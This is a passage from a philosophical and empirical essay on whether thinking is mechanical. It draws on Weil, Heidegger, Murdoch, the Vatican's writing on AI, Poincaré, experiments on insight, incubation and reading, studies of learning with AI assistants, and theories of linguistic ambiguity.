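A machine avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to accept a rule before following it. Its designers build it so that the first two statements cause it to write down the conclusion. The argument shows that thinking can't consist only of adding statements to a list, but it doesn't show that thinking also requires a grasp of truth that no mechanism could have. A follower of Aquinas could reply that causes also produce what a faulty machine writes, so causes alone don't explain how anyone knows that a conclusion is correct. This reply returns to the dispute over whether following rules can amount to understanding.

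Another answer is that hidden steps might produce something that isn't itself a series of steps. A mason builds an arch one stone at a time, but the finished arch stands because all its stones press on one another at once, and taking one out may bring down the rest. If understanding is like this, it would count against the claim that intelligence is separable, but not against the claim that it is mechanical, since an arch is mechanical too. Nobody can tell by introspection whether understanding is like an arch. The experiments on damaged brains and artificial networks are better evidence, but their results are mixed.

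### Waiting instead of searching

The French philosopher Simone Weil thought the mind had to become receptive. In *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies*, published in English after her death, Weil (1951) connects study with prayer, which she thought consists of attention. She defined attention as suspending one's thought and leaving it empty and open to its object. Her French definition also includes the word *disponible*, which her translator rendered as "detached". Springsted, in *Attention, Availability, and the Reading of Books*, argues for a different sense. The word ordinarily means "available", which suggests readiness more than withdrawal.

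Weil applied this to writing. Literary Hub's *Simone Weil's Radical Conception of Attention* quotes her description of waiting for the right word to come to the pen "while we merely reject all inadequate words".

Receptiveness would contradict the claim that intelligence is mechanical if what the thinker receives came from outside any chain of causes or rules. Weil may have believed something like this, since she thought the highest attention could make contact with God. Gorman notes that Aquinas also allowed for the Holy Spirit giving people contemplation without any prior reasoning. It is hard to see how anyone could test whether this happens.

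In a weaker sense, receptiveness means only that people don't search deliberately, which is compatible with the whole mechanical view. Weil's writer receives words and rejects the bad ones, and a program can do the same by generating words and testing them. Not knowing where the words come from shows only that the writer is unaware of the process. Weil could still be right that looking too hard makes people settle for the wrong word, just as trying to fall asleep can keep someone awake.

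Weil also complicates the idea that contemplation has no purpose. She thought that students should work without any wish for good marks, but she recommended school exercises because they train the attention for prayer. In *Frye's Review of Joseph Pieper's Leisure*, the critic Northrop Frye similarly argued that Pieper's account needed to explain how leisure returns to the active world and informs it. Without that explanation, Frye thought, praising leisure would lead to the paradoxes of quietism, such as the doctrine that to act is to offend God.

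That explanation attributes effects to contemplation, so people can ask how to improve those effects. They may have to improve them indirectly, as novelty search did in Lehman and Stanley's harder maze. A student who keeps wondering whether her attention is improving, for example, isn't paying attention to the geometry.

### Questioning the purpose

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger contrasted calculative and meditative thinking in a 1955 speech commemorating the composer Conradin Kreutzer. Calculative thinking, he said, takes certain conditions as given and works out how to use them for a purpose. It needn't involve numbers, and it "races from one prospect to the next". Meditative thinking considers the meaning of what people are doing. He thought both were necessary, but feared that people would come to accept calculation as the only kind of thinking.

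One of Heidegger's examples was atomic energy. The practical question in 1955 was how to control it safely. Heidegger also wanted people to ask how they had come to treat nature as "a gigantic gasoline station". He said this kind of thinking takes effort and practice, and that a thinker may have to wait as a farmer waits for seed to ripen.

Heidegger's meditative thinking is meant to question purposes themselves, which makes it a stronger challenge to the claim about optimisation than the idea that contemplation has no purpose. Optimising requires an objective function, and someone has to choose it. A program could choose between objectives by using a further one, but someone would then have to choose that.

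Such thinking may still be able to go in steps, as Heidegger's own speech does. He notes that Kreutzer came from the region, asks whether great work needs roots in native soil, asks whether people still have such roots, and then looks for what is destroying those roots. Machines can also question what they have been given, since some AI agents learned to distrust a faulty heat-flow simulator. But they did so to complete a task, whereas Heidegger wanted people to ask whether a task was worth setting.

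He also gave no clear way to tell when meditation has gone wrong. His suggestion about native soil, for example, is doubtful, because Handel was born in Halle and wrote *Messiah* in London. Calculations can also be wrong, but they are often easier to check.

### Looking again

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch borrowed Weil's idea of attention in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). She imagines a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. The mother finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished, noisy and childish, yet always treats her beautifully. Murdoch supposes that the young woman has since emigrated or died, so that what follows happens only in the mother's mind. The mother reflects that she may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see the young woman as refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, and delightfully youthful instead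 of childish.

Murdoch thought the mother had done something important, although her behaviour had not changed. Aquinas described a similar connection between seeing and caring. He thought that people contemplate what they love, and that the delight of seeing it makes them love it more.

If attention changes what people care about, it creates a problem for optimisation, because an objective function normally stays fixed while a process searches for the best result. If the mother had started with a fixed scale that scored dignity high and noise low, thinking harder would only have made the young woman's low score more exact. The example also suggests that seeing and valuing are hard to separate. The mother couldn't first establish that the young woman was childish and then decide whether to mind.

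Someone who believes in optimisation could say that the mother's deeper aim all along was to be fair. That may be true, but she couldn't have written down in advance what fairness would require. She found out only by looking. She may also have been deceiving herself for her son's sake, and Murdoch recognised that some people would think so.

The change could still be measurable and mechanical. The mother would now describe her daughter-in-law differently if asked, so a questionnaire might detect the change even though the mother's manners didn't show it. Training can also alter what an AI model favours. Murdoch's example is strong evidence that good thinking isn't always the pursuit of a target fixed in advance, and it would still be if every event in the mother's brain followed exact laws.

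### What the Vatican says about machines

*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document that Pope Francis approved, comes close to Carr's wording when it objects to the presumption that the mind's activities "can be broken down into digitized steps that machines can replicate". It calls this view functionalist and says the view assumes that the mind's functions are entirely quantifiable. Functionalism in the philosophers' sense doesn't require either assumption, since it leaves open whether a mental state performs its function in steps.

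The Vatican describes *ratio* and *intellectus* as two sides of human intelligence, which it says has "an essential contemplative dimension" beyond any useful purpose. It holds that AI remains within a "logical-mathematical framework" and can at most do "calculative thinking", a phrase that recalls Heidegger. It also argues that human intelligence grows through a body, relationships and a moral life, and that people can gain wisdom from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in a way that no device working only with data can match.

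Language models don't fit this distinction neatly, even though it seems to suggest that machines have *ratio* without *intellectus*. A model can answer a question without writing out any reasoning, but this takes a huge number of operations, so it isn't a simple gaze. Aquinas thought reasoning went from one understood truth to the next, and the model's multiplications and additions don't do that.

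The Vatican disagrees with the mechanical view most deeply about the soul. It teaches that body and soul form a single nature, and that the human intellect can go beyond the material world because it belongs to the soul. If that is true, intelligence isn't wholly mechanical. But the Vatican bases this on Scripture and Christian tradition, which won't persuade people who don't accept their authority. It adds that a future AI might appear truly intelligent and still be only "functional in nature", so no achievement by a machine could prove the Vatican wrong.

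Some of the contrast is easier to test. The Vatican mentions that human intelligence can produce surprising insights, seemingly to set it apart from AI. But Claude's suggestion for the Riemann proof surprised an expert mathematician, so this no longer separates people from machines, at least in mathematics. The Vatican was more careful about moral discernment, which it said AI could not "currently" replicate.

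Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. In a passage quoted by LaPresse (2026), he writes that no machine will ever replace the splendour of humanity, and that true progress comes partly from "an intelligence willing to listen". The phrase resembles Weil's idea of attention, but Leo is urging people to remain human. He gives no argument there about how intelligence works, and a person can be willing to listen whether or not the brain is a machine.

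## Experiments on insight, rest and slow reading

Some people value contemplation for its own sake, but many defenders of slow thinking also say it produces better ideas, a claim that experiments can test. Their most famous evidence is a story the French mathematician Henri Poincaré told in *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908).

Poincaré had spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain kind of function couldn't exist. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep, and by morning he had shown that some existed. He then left his home in Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt completely certain, went on with a conversation, and confirmed the idea when he returned to Caen.

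Poincaré thought his mind had gone on working without his knowledge. He considered the simpler explanation that rest refreshes people, but found it less probable. But he was writing more than 25 years later and chose the stories himself. Someone who thinks about mathematics most days will sometimes have a good idea on an omnibus, and is unlikely to remember the journeys when he had none. Poincaré also admitted that his feeling of certainty was sometimes wrong, especially about ideas that came to him when he was half asleep in bed.

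Poincaré held that mathematical work "could not be done by a machine however perfect". He argued that fixed rules would produce endless useless combinations of ideas, and that the rules for choosing the good ones are too delicate to state. But his own explanation is largely mechanical. He suggested that ideas collide blindly in the unconscious mind, like molecules in a gas, and that only the combinations that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. In his account, conscious work beforehand helps by setting the right ideas in motion. A machine could easily form the combinations, and although choosing among them is harder, trained networks can now make delicate choices by rules that nobody can state.

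Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* quotes the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who wrote in 1851 that answers came to him days after he stopped thinking about a problem. He compared the process that produced them to an adding machine, whose workings were just as mysterious to him.

The English social psychologist Graham Wallas turned reports like Poincaré's into four stages in *The Art of Thought* (1926).

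- *Preparation:* the thinker deliberately investigates the problem from every side.
- *Incubation:* the thinker sets the unsolved problem aside before returning to it.
- *Illumination:* the idea arrives, often suddenly.
- *Verification:* the thinker deliberately checks the idea and works it out exactly.

Wallas looked for steps in creative thought, though he said that they constantly overlap, since someone can be incubating one problem while verifying another. He also saw pauses as a way to make thinking more efficient. The Marginalian's article *The Art of Thought* (2013) quotes his advice to spend a break from one problem on others, because this "economizes time". He thought people could often get more done by starting several problems and leaving them unfinished than by finishing each at one sitting.

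### Feeling close to an answer

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people can feel a solution approaching. They gave students algebra problems, such as factorising x² + 6x + 9, and puzzles that seem to need a sudden insight. One puzzle asked when water lilies that double in area every 24 hours, and cover a lake in 60 days, cover half of it (day 59). Every 15 seconds, the students marked a scale from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the answer.

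Thirty-nine students gave usable ratings. The ratings tended to rise gradually in the last minute before a correct algebra answer, but for insight puzzles they rose little until the correct answer came. The students also overestimated their chances on the insight puzzles, expecting to solve 59 per cent but solving 34 per cent, compared with 73 and 55 per cent for algebra. Their rankings of which insight puzzles they would solve barely correlated with their results (0.08), whereas the group's success rate on each puzzle predicted individual results well (0.77).

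In an earlier experiment, Metcalfe had found that steadily rising ratings were more typical of wrong answers. But a student who feels no progress may still be making some. Metcalfe and Wiebe also left out puzzles that people in earlier experiments had described as a grind, which made them more likely to find a difference between the two kinds of problem. The pattern doesn't always appear. When people had to work out how magic tricks were done, their ratings before solutions they called insights were no different from their ratings before other solutions.

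Sudden answers seem to be right more often. In one of several experiments that Carola Salvi and colleagues reported in 2016, people looked for a word that goes with three others, as *apple* goes with *crab*, *pine* and *sauce*. Answers that people said had come suddenly were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those they said they had worked out step by step. The difference may come partly from guessing, because the puzzles had a time limit. When time is running out, someone working step by step can guess from a half-finished solution, but someone waiting for an insight has no partial answer to offer.

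The feeling of insight can also mislead. In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed people statements with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". People tended to rate a statement as truer if they felt a sudden insight when they unscrambled the word, even though that feeling was no evidence that the statement was true.

### Setting a problem aside

Poincaré couldn't know whether he would have solved his problem sooner by staying at his desk. In a typical experiment on incubation, one group works on a problem for ten minutes without stopping. Another works for five, takes a break, and works for five more. Both groups spend the same time on the problem, so a difference in their results should come from the break.

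Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 such studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009). On average, a break raised performance by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a break did better than about 61 per cent of people who didn't. The benefit was larger for tasks with many possible answers, such as thinking of uses for a brick, than for word or picture puzzles. It was also larger when people worked longer before the break, and smaller when they did a demanding task during it. For word puzzles, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting.

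Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, analysed 195 results from 52 studies and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.25 to 0.53. They found that the effect depended on whether people received helpful, irrelevant or misleading hints. Unlike Sio and Ormerod, they found no clear sign that it depended on how demanding the break was.

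Breaks probably help a little, but both averages may be too high if researchers were less likely to publish experiments in which a break did nothing. Sio and Hugues Lortie-Forgues found signs of publication bias in a neighbouring field when they examined 169 studies of creativity training in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*. Many of those studies were also badly designed.

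Another objection is that these experiments usually match the time people spend on the problem, not the total time. If the break lasts ten minutes, the group that takes it finishes ten minutes later, and the other group might have done better with ten more minutes of work. Wallas's method avoids losing this time by filling the break with another problem. But that works only if the other problem doesn't spoil the break's benefit, and the two reviews disagree about whether it does.

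### Daydreaming and unconscious choices

Two popular explanations of why breaks help began with experiments. In 2012 Benjamin Baird and colleagues asked 145 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. One group then spent twelve minutes on a demanding memory task, a second did an easy task, a third sat quietly, and a fourth had no break. When all four groups tried the same objects again, the easy-task group did about 40 per cent better than before, and no other group improved. The easy-task group also reported more mind-wandering than the group given the demanding task.

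The easy task might have helped for some reason other than daydreaming, because Baird and colleagues assigned people to tasks, not to daydreaming. If daydreaming does make people more creative, it is also hard to see why the people who sat quietly didn't improve, since they had plenty of opportunity to daydream.

Later results were mixed. Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane interrupted people during the break to ask what they were thinking about, and found no reliable link between mind-wandering and later creativity. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation in Divergent and Convergent Creative Thinking* contrasts their method with Baird's questionnaire. *Propensity or diversity?* reports that by 2022 only three of six studies of tasks with many possible answers had supported the link. In one study where people had to discover a rule, those who succeeded after the break had let their minds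 wander more, but they had also rated themselves as more creative.

Some evidence still supports the idea that mind wandering helps creative work. McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025), in *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*, report that people whose minds wandered more during a break improved more on a writing task. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards. But the finding is a correlation, and people who like what they are writing may both drift off more during a dull break and write better when they return.

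The evidence for the second explanation is weaker. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues gave 80 students descriptions of four imaginary cars, one of which had the most good features. Some students then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. Thinking helped when each car had four features, but when each had twelve, about 60 per cent of the distracted students chose the best car, compared with about a quarter of those who had thought about the cars. The researchers concluded that people should leave complicated choices to unconscious thought.

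Someone choosing blindly among four cars would be right a quarter of the time, so four minutes of thinking had apparently not helped. Each group had only about twenty students, so the difference between 60 and 25 per cent is about seven people.

In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for the distracted ones. When they combined the earlier experiments, they found the advantage mainly in the small ones. A small experiment gives a convincing result only when the difference it measures is very large, so if journals prefer convincing results, the small experiments they publish will tend to report differences that are too large. The 2015 result is only weak evidence against breaks in general, because choosing between cars after reading all the facts is a different task from solving a puzzle after getting stuck on it.

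### How a pause could work mechanically

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater thinks there is no unconscious work to explain. In Nautilus' *There Is No Such Thing as Unconscious Thought* (2018), he argues that a hard problem needs most of the brain, which can deal with only one set of information at a time. On this view, Poincaré's brain can't have been doing mathematics while he was busy talking. A reply, Nautilus' *Many of Our Beliefs Are Unconscious* (2018), gives the example of experienced drivers who can hold a conversation while crossing a busy city. But Chater makes an exception for routine and highly practised activities, which don't include discovering new mathematics.

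A break could still help by letting people forget a wrong approach. In 1991 Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship asked people to find a word that goes with three others, such as *salt* for *lick*, *sprinkle* and *mines*. Some people also saw misleading words, such as *tongue*, *rain* and *gold*. They solved fewer puzzles at first, and a break helped them more than it helped the others. Restarting can also help computer programs that solve logic puzzles, which often abandon a search that is going badly and start again, while keeping some of what they have learned.

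On another account, thinking about a problem makes related memories more active, and this activity spreads to other memories. An answer may become active enough for a chance remark to bring it to mind, but not enough for the person to recall it unaided. In 1987 Ilan Yaniv and David Meyer gave people definitions of rare words. When people couldn't recall a word but felt they knew it, they were later quicker to recognise it as a real word. This suggests the failed search had left the word partly active.

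These explanations make different predictions about how long a break should be. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compare several theories in *The incubation effect of creative thinking*. If a wrong assumption disappears as soon as people turn their attention elsewhere, the length of the break shouldn't matter. If people forget it gradually, longer breaks should help more. Other accounts favour a break of medium length.

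Sébastien Hélie and Ron Sun built a computer model of incubation in 2010. It has one network for explicit knowledge, which a person could put into words, and another for implicit knowledge, which a person couldn't.

1. Both networks work on the problem and give support to possible answers.
2. The model combines the support and turns it into probabilities.
3. If the highest probability passes a threshold, the model gives an answer.
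4. If not, it goes back to work. During a break, only the implicit network continues.

The probability of answer *i*, which has support *sᵢ*, is

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/α) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/α)

This has the same form as the attention weights in a language model. A higher α brings the probabilities closer together, so the model gives unlikely answers more often.

Suppose α is 1 and the probability threshold is 0.8. Two wrong answers have support of 1 and 0.5, and the right answer starts with support of 0.8. Its probability is 0.34, less than the 0.41 of the leading wrong answer. If the implicit network gradually raises its support to 2, its probability becomes 0.63, which is still below the threshold, so the model produces no answer. At a support of 3, the probability is 0.82, and the model produces the right answer.

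A person who could notice only the last step of a gradual process would report a sudden insight. This could explain why Metcalfe and Wiebe's students felt no closer to the answer until they had it. Unnoticed progress could also make a pause useful, even if thinking is entirely mechanical.

Hélie and Sun showed that the model could reproduce several published results. In one, people recalled as many of a set of drawings as they could, then later recalled some they had missed, and they recovered more after a longer break. This is good evidence that such a mechanism can produce the effects of a break, but weaker evidence that people's brains use it. The evidence is especially weak for hard problems, since remembering a drawing is much easier than finding a link between two branches of mathematics.

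### Reading on paper and on screens

Carr thought that sustained, undistracted reading opens "quiet spaces" in which people make their own associations and develop ideas. He cites the psychologist Maryanne Wolf for the view that deep reading can't be distinguished from deep thinking. Apart from anecdotes, his main evidence that people were losing this ability was a study of computer logs from two research sites. Visitors typically read only one or two pages of an article or book before leaving, and there was no sign that they returned to the long articles they saved. But the logs don't show what the same people would have done in a library. Researchers also flick through printed journals, and skimming is a sensible way to find out which articles are worth reading closely.

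Better evidence comes from experiments in which people read on paper or on a screen and then answer questions. In 2018 Pablo Delgado and colleagues combined 54 studies with more than 170,000 participants. People understood texts better on paper, by 0.21 standard deviations, so the average reader on paper did better than about 58 per cent of readers on screens. The gap was larger when people had limited time, and it appeared with informational texts but not when the texts were only stories. That fits badly with one of Carr's examples, a man who said he could no longer read *War and Peace*.

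This supports Carr to some extent, but the studies compared similar texts in the two forms, mostly without the links, advertisements and messages that he blamed for distracting people. They may therefore underestimate the harm of reading online. But they measured how well people understood a particular text, whereas Carr claimed that years of reading online had changed how he read everything, including books.

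Lidia Altamura and colleagues addressed that claim more directly in 2023 by combining studies of reading habits, with about 470,000 participants in all. The correlation between reading on screens for pleasure and understanding texts was only 0.055, which accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the variation. Earlier reviews had found a much stronger link for printed books. If screens were badly damaging people's ability to read, one might expect a clearly negative correlation. But we can't infer cause from these figures, because people who understand texts easily are also more likely to read for pleasure.

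### Thinking with AI assistance

An AI assistant can remove more of the work than a search engine can. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of simply giving answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice, and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

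Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar drawback among programmers in 2026. They asked 52 people to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The group with AI wasn't significantly faster, and scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it do the work, though they had chosen how to use it and may already have been keener to learn.

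These experiments suggest that people can learn less when they are spared the effort that would have taught them. They don't show that slower is always better, because the students who had hints did not do measurably worse in the exam. They also don't show that AI permanently weakens people's ability to think, because the experiments were short and people who do badly on a test of new material can still go back and learn it.

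In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain areas, and most couldn't accurately quote from an essay they had just finished. The poor recall is easier to interpret, since people remember less of what they didn't write. The weaker connections could mean shallower thinking, or only that the task had become easier. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which they changed methods, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting effects.

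These studies measured comprehension, recall, exam marks or brain activity, but not contemplation. Comprehension tests measure how well readers understood what the author wrote, whereas Carr was concerned with what readers go on to think for themselves. Researchers could test whether slow reading produces more ideas by asking people, a week after they read a book, what else it had made them think about, and comparing those who read it on paper with those who read it on a phone. That wouldn't test the older claim that contemplation is worth doing even when it produces nothing.

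## What ambiguity contributes

Readers can interpret the same book differently partly because many words have more than one meaning. Carr complained that Google treats ambiguity as a bug to fix rather than an opening for insight.

A word or sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, and vague if it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean a son or daughter of any age, or a young person. In the second sense it is also vague, because no birthday clearly ends childhood. Uncertainty is about what someone knows. A man who hears a voice through a wall may be uncertain whether it belongs to a child, even if the speaker is five years old.

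The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning she intended, but can't make a vague word like "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen by intending it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because "tall" could mean taller than 185 centimetres, or taller than 186, and so on. It adds that these meanings are closely related, unlike the two meanings of "bat".

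### A language with one meaning for each sign

Ambiguity can make a bad argument look valid. One example is the argument that no child should work, and everyone is somebody's child, so nobody should work. Gottlob Frege, like Leibniz before him, wanted a notation in which this couldn't happen. In an 1892 essay he accepted that people may attach different senses to a name if they refer to the same thing. One person may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and another as the man from Stagira who taught Alexander the Great. But he wrote in a footnote, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) quotes, that such variation "ought not to occur in a perfect language".

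Frege's notation of 1879 could already separate meanings that English runs together. "Every child knows a song" may mean that each child knows some song or other, or that there is one song they all know. In modern symbols, with K(x, y) for "child x knows song y", the two meanings are

∀x ∃y K(x, y): for every child there is a song that the child knows

∃y ∀x K(x, y): there is a song that every child knows

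If Ann knows only "Greensleeves" and Ben knows only "Frère Jacques", the first formula is true and the second is false. A machine that reasons by form needs one or the other, because different conclusions follow from them.

Frege didn't expect people to talk this way. He compared his notation to a microscope, which is better than the eye for some scientific work but useless for most other things.

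Ludwig Wittgenstein shared much of Frege's ideal as a young man, but attacked it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Frege had compared a concept to an area on the ground and said that an area without a sharp boundary isn't an area at all. Wittgenstein replied that it makes sense to point and say "Stand roughly there". A photographer arranging a family can say this without chalking a line round each person's feet. The example shows that a more exact instruction isn't always better, but it is a case of useful vagueness and gives no reason to want words with two meanings.

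### Reusing the easy words

The linguist Noam Chomsky has cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue instead that an efficient language will be ambiguous whenever context helps listeners work out what a speaker means.

Their argument measures uncertainty in bits. If each possible meaning *m* has probability P(*m*), a listener's uncertainty is

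H = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

Suppose people talk about only four things, all equally often: a wooden bat, a leather ball, a flying bat and a ball with dancing. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a language that worked without context would need four words, or two binary digits per message. Now suppose people mention the first two only at cricket matches and the other two only at a haunted castle. A listener who knows where she is has only 1 bit of uncertainty, because she is choosing between two possibilities. The words "bat" and "ball" are then enough, and each message needs one binary digit instead of two. Someone who read "bat" without context would think the language badly designed, but listeners at the match or the castle would understand it.

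The saving depends on how much the context reveals. If one remark in ten at each place is about the other place, the uncertainty in context rises to about 1.47 bits. Two words can supply only 1 bit, so a listener who always goes by the place will be wrong one time in ten. Speakers could avoid these errors by adding a word in the unusual cases, as in "cricket bat", and would still average only 1.1 words a remark.

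A second argument is that ambiguity lets us reuse words that are easy to say and understand. If two meanings hardly ever come up in the same context, giving both the easier word saves effort. Pilots do the reverse when they say "Bravo" for B, because a noisy radio makes the extra effort worthwhile.

Speakers take little trouble to avoid ambiguity. Wasow, in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, notes that they routinely ignore the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim to avoid it. In one experiment that Piantadosi and colleagues describe, people who could see a large bat and a small one said "small bat" to make clear which they meant, but they were much less likely to say "baseball bat" when the other bat was an animal.

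If languages reuse easy words, short, common and typical-sounding words should have the most meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this on about 65,000 English word forms, 311,000 German ones and 278,000 Dutch ones. Shorter and more common forms did have more meanings in all three languages. Forms with typical sounds had more meanings in German and Dutch, but in English the main analysis found a very weak effect in the opposite of the predicted direction. They also counted how many words each syllable appears in. Shorter syllables appeared in more words in English and Dutch, but in German longer syllables did.

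Chance might explain much of this. There are only 676 two-letter strings but nearly 457,000 four-letter ones, so if people named things at random, short names would coincide more often. In 2020 Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen generated artificial vocabularies with the same word lengths and sound patterns as five real languages, including these three. The artificial vocabularies tended to have more words that sound alike than the real ones, and concentrated them more heavily in short, easy forms. Real languages may therefore avoid such words to some extent. The argument in bits still shows that a good code can be ambiguous, but it can't explain how languages came to have so much ambiguity.

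Another objection, from the linguist Svenonius in *Language is only used for communication*, is that Piantadosi and colleagues misunderstood Chomsky. Chomsky uses "language" to mean a biological capacity for structured computation. People could reuse easy words very efficiently even if that capacity had evolved for something other than communication.

Even if Piantadosi and colleagues are right, they don't give Carr much support. On their account, ambiguity isn't a bug, but only because it saves time and effort, and Carr accused Google of caring too much about that kind of efficiency.

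### Two readings of one sentence

Reusing words saves effort only if listeners can quickly find the right meaning. *Tracking the Continuity of Language Comprehension* (Farmer, Cargill and colleagues, 2007) investigates how they do this with briefly ambiguous sentences. In some theories, a listener follows one reading and starts again if it fails, while in others, both readings are partly active and compete.

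Forty students used a mouse to move pictures around a screen. One display showed an apple on a towel, an empty towel, a box and a flower, and the students heard "Put the apple on the towel in the box." Until the last three words, this sounds like an instruction to put the apple on the empty towel. As the students moved the apple to the box, their paths bent towards the empty towel more than when they heard "the apple that's on the towel". When a second apple, on a napkin, replaced the flower, the extra bend disappeared. "On the towel" now helped identify which apple to move, so the students evidently used the scene as well as the grammar to interpret the sentence.

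As in Spivey and colleagues' experiment with single spoken words, students choosing one reading each time should have produced two groups of paths, unless nearly everyone chose wrongly. About 5 per cent of paths went all the way to the wrong towel, but most were between such a path and a straight line. The same measure of two peaks was 0.43, below the cutoff of 0.555. Farmer and colleagues concluded that both readings were active at once.

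That conclusion depends on the measure being able to detect two groups. For a deliberate mix of paths from the ambiguous and clear sentences, the measure was 0.572, only just above the cutoff, so it could easily miss two groups that overlap. A listener who followed one reading at a time could also produce a smooth range of bends by noticing the mistake sooner on some trials than on others. The experiment shows that the wrong reading affects the hand's movement before people settle on the right one, but not that they consider both readings at once.

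### Ambiguity as a source of ideas

Sometimes a listener needs to keep both readings, unlike the students, who needed to discard one. In *Romeo and Juliet*, the dying Mercutio says that anyone who asks for him tomorrow will find him "a grave man", and a listener has to hear both "serious" and "buried" to get the joke.

The English critic William Empson made much larger claims for ambiguity in *Seven Types of Ambiguity* (1930). One of his examples is Shakespeare's comparison of winter branches to "bare ruined choirs, where late the sweet birds sang". Empson says the comparison works partly because choirs are places for singing and have carved wooden seats, and because the building around them once looked like a forest, with stained glass for leaves. The line may also recall the monasteries that Henry VIII closed. Empson thought that all these reasons contribute to the line's beauty, and that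 readers don't know which to keep most clearly in mind.

This is ambiguity only in a loose sense, because "choirs" here has one meaning (the part of a church where the singers sit) and many associations. Empson's fifth type is closer to what Carr calls an opening for insight. In it, a writer discovers an idea while writing, and so makes a comparison that fits neither the old thought nor the new one exactly. Writers may well do this, but Empson inferred it from finished poems, and a finished poem records the poet's thinking no better than a finished proof records a mathematician's search.

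Words can also be open without anyone intending it. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most everyday concepts have "open texture", meaning that a case their users never considered may always turn up. He asked what people would say about a cat that grew gigantic, or that came back to life after dying. Unlike "heap", which already has doubtful cases, "cat" has hardly any until such a creature appears. Deciding about a new case can lead to new ideas. Mathematicians calculated with the square root of −1 for a long time before they agreed that it was a number, and they couldn't have settled the question by looking up what "number" meant.

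The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied this to law using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is unclear. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions research in which people disagreed with one another, and even with themselves on different occasions, about whether a lift is a vehicle. In 1958 Lon Fuller objected that even Hart's clear cases depend on a rule's purpose, since it is doubtful that the ban would stop veterans from mounting a working army lorry on a pedestal as a memorial.

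In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why legislators can't remove all such doubts in advance. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and they don't yet know exactly what they want. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have asked whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of children in electric toy cars. When the children arrive, someone has to decide, and the decision makes the purpose of the rule more definite.

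In 2008 Franck Zenasni and colleagues tested whether people who tolerate ambiguity are more creative. They had 34 teenagers and their parents fill in questionnaires about tolerance of ambiguity and do creative tasks, such as writing a story. The more tolerant people tended to do better. But in a group of 34, a correlation has to be about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and the true figure could then be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.6. Larger studies of openness to experience, a broader trait that overlaps with tolerance of ambiguity, typically report correlations with creativity of about 0.2 to 0.3, which would account for only 4 to 9 per cent of the variation.

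These correlations don't show what causes what. Tolerating ambiguity might make people creative, but people who do creative work might also get used to not knowing how it will turn out, or education might increase both. The questionnaires also count unfamiliar or unclear situations, such as starting a job without instructions, as ambiguous. Someone who enjoys those situations could still be poor at noticing the double meaning in a pun.

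### Probabilities over meanings

None of this puts ambiguity beyond computation. A program can store an ambiguous word as a list of meanings with a probability for each. Suppose that a guest at the haunted castle hears "bat" and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it means the animal. She then hears that somebody "swung it". If people say this about half the wooden bats they mention but only one in a hundred of the animals, the calculation is

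0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the wooden bat

0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the animal

The probability of a wooden bat is now 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or 85 per cent. The program never had to choose one meaning, and it could keep adjusting the probabilities as more evidence came in.

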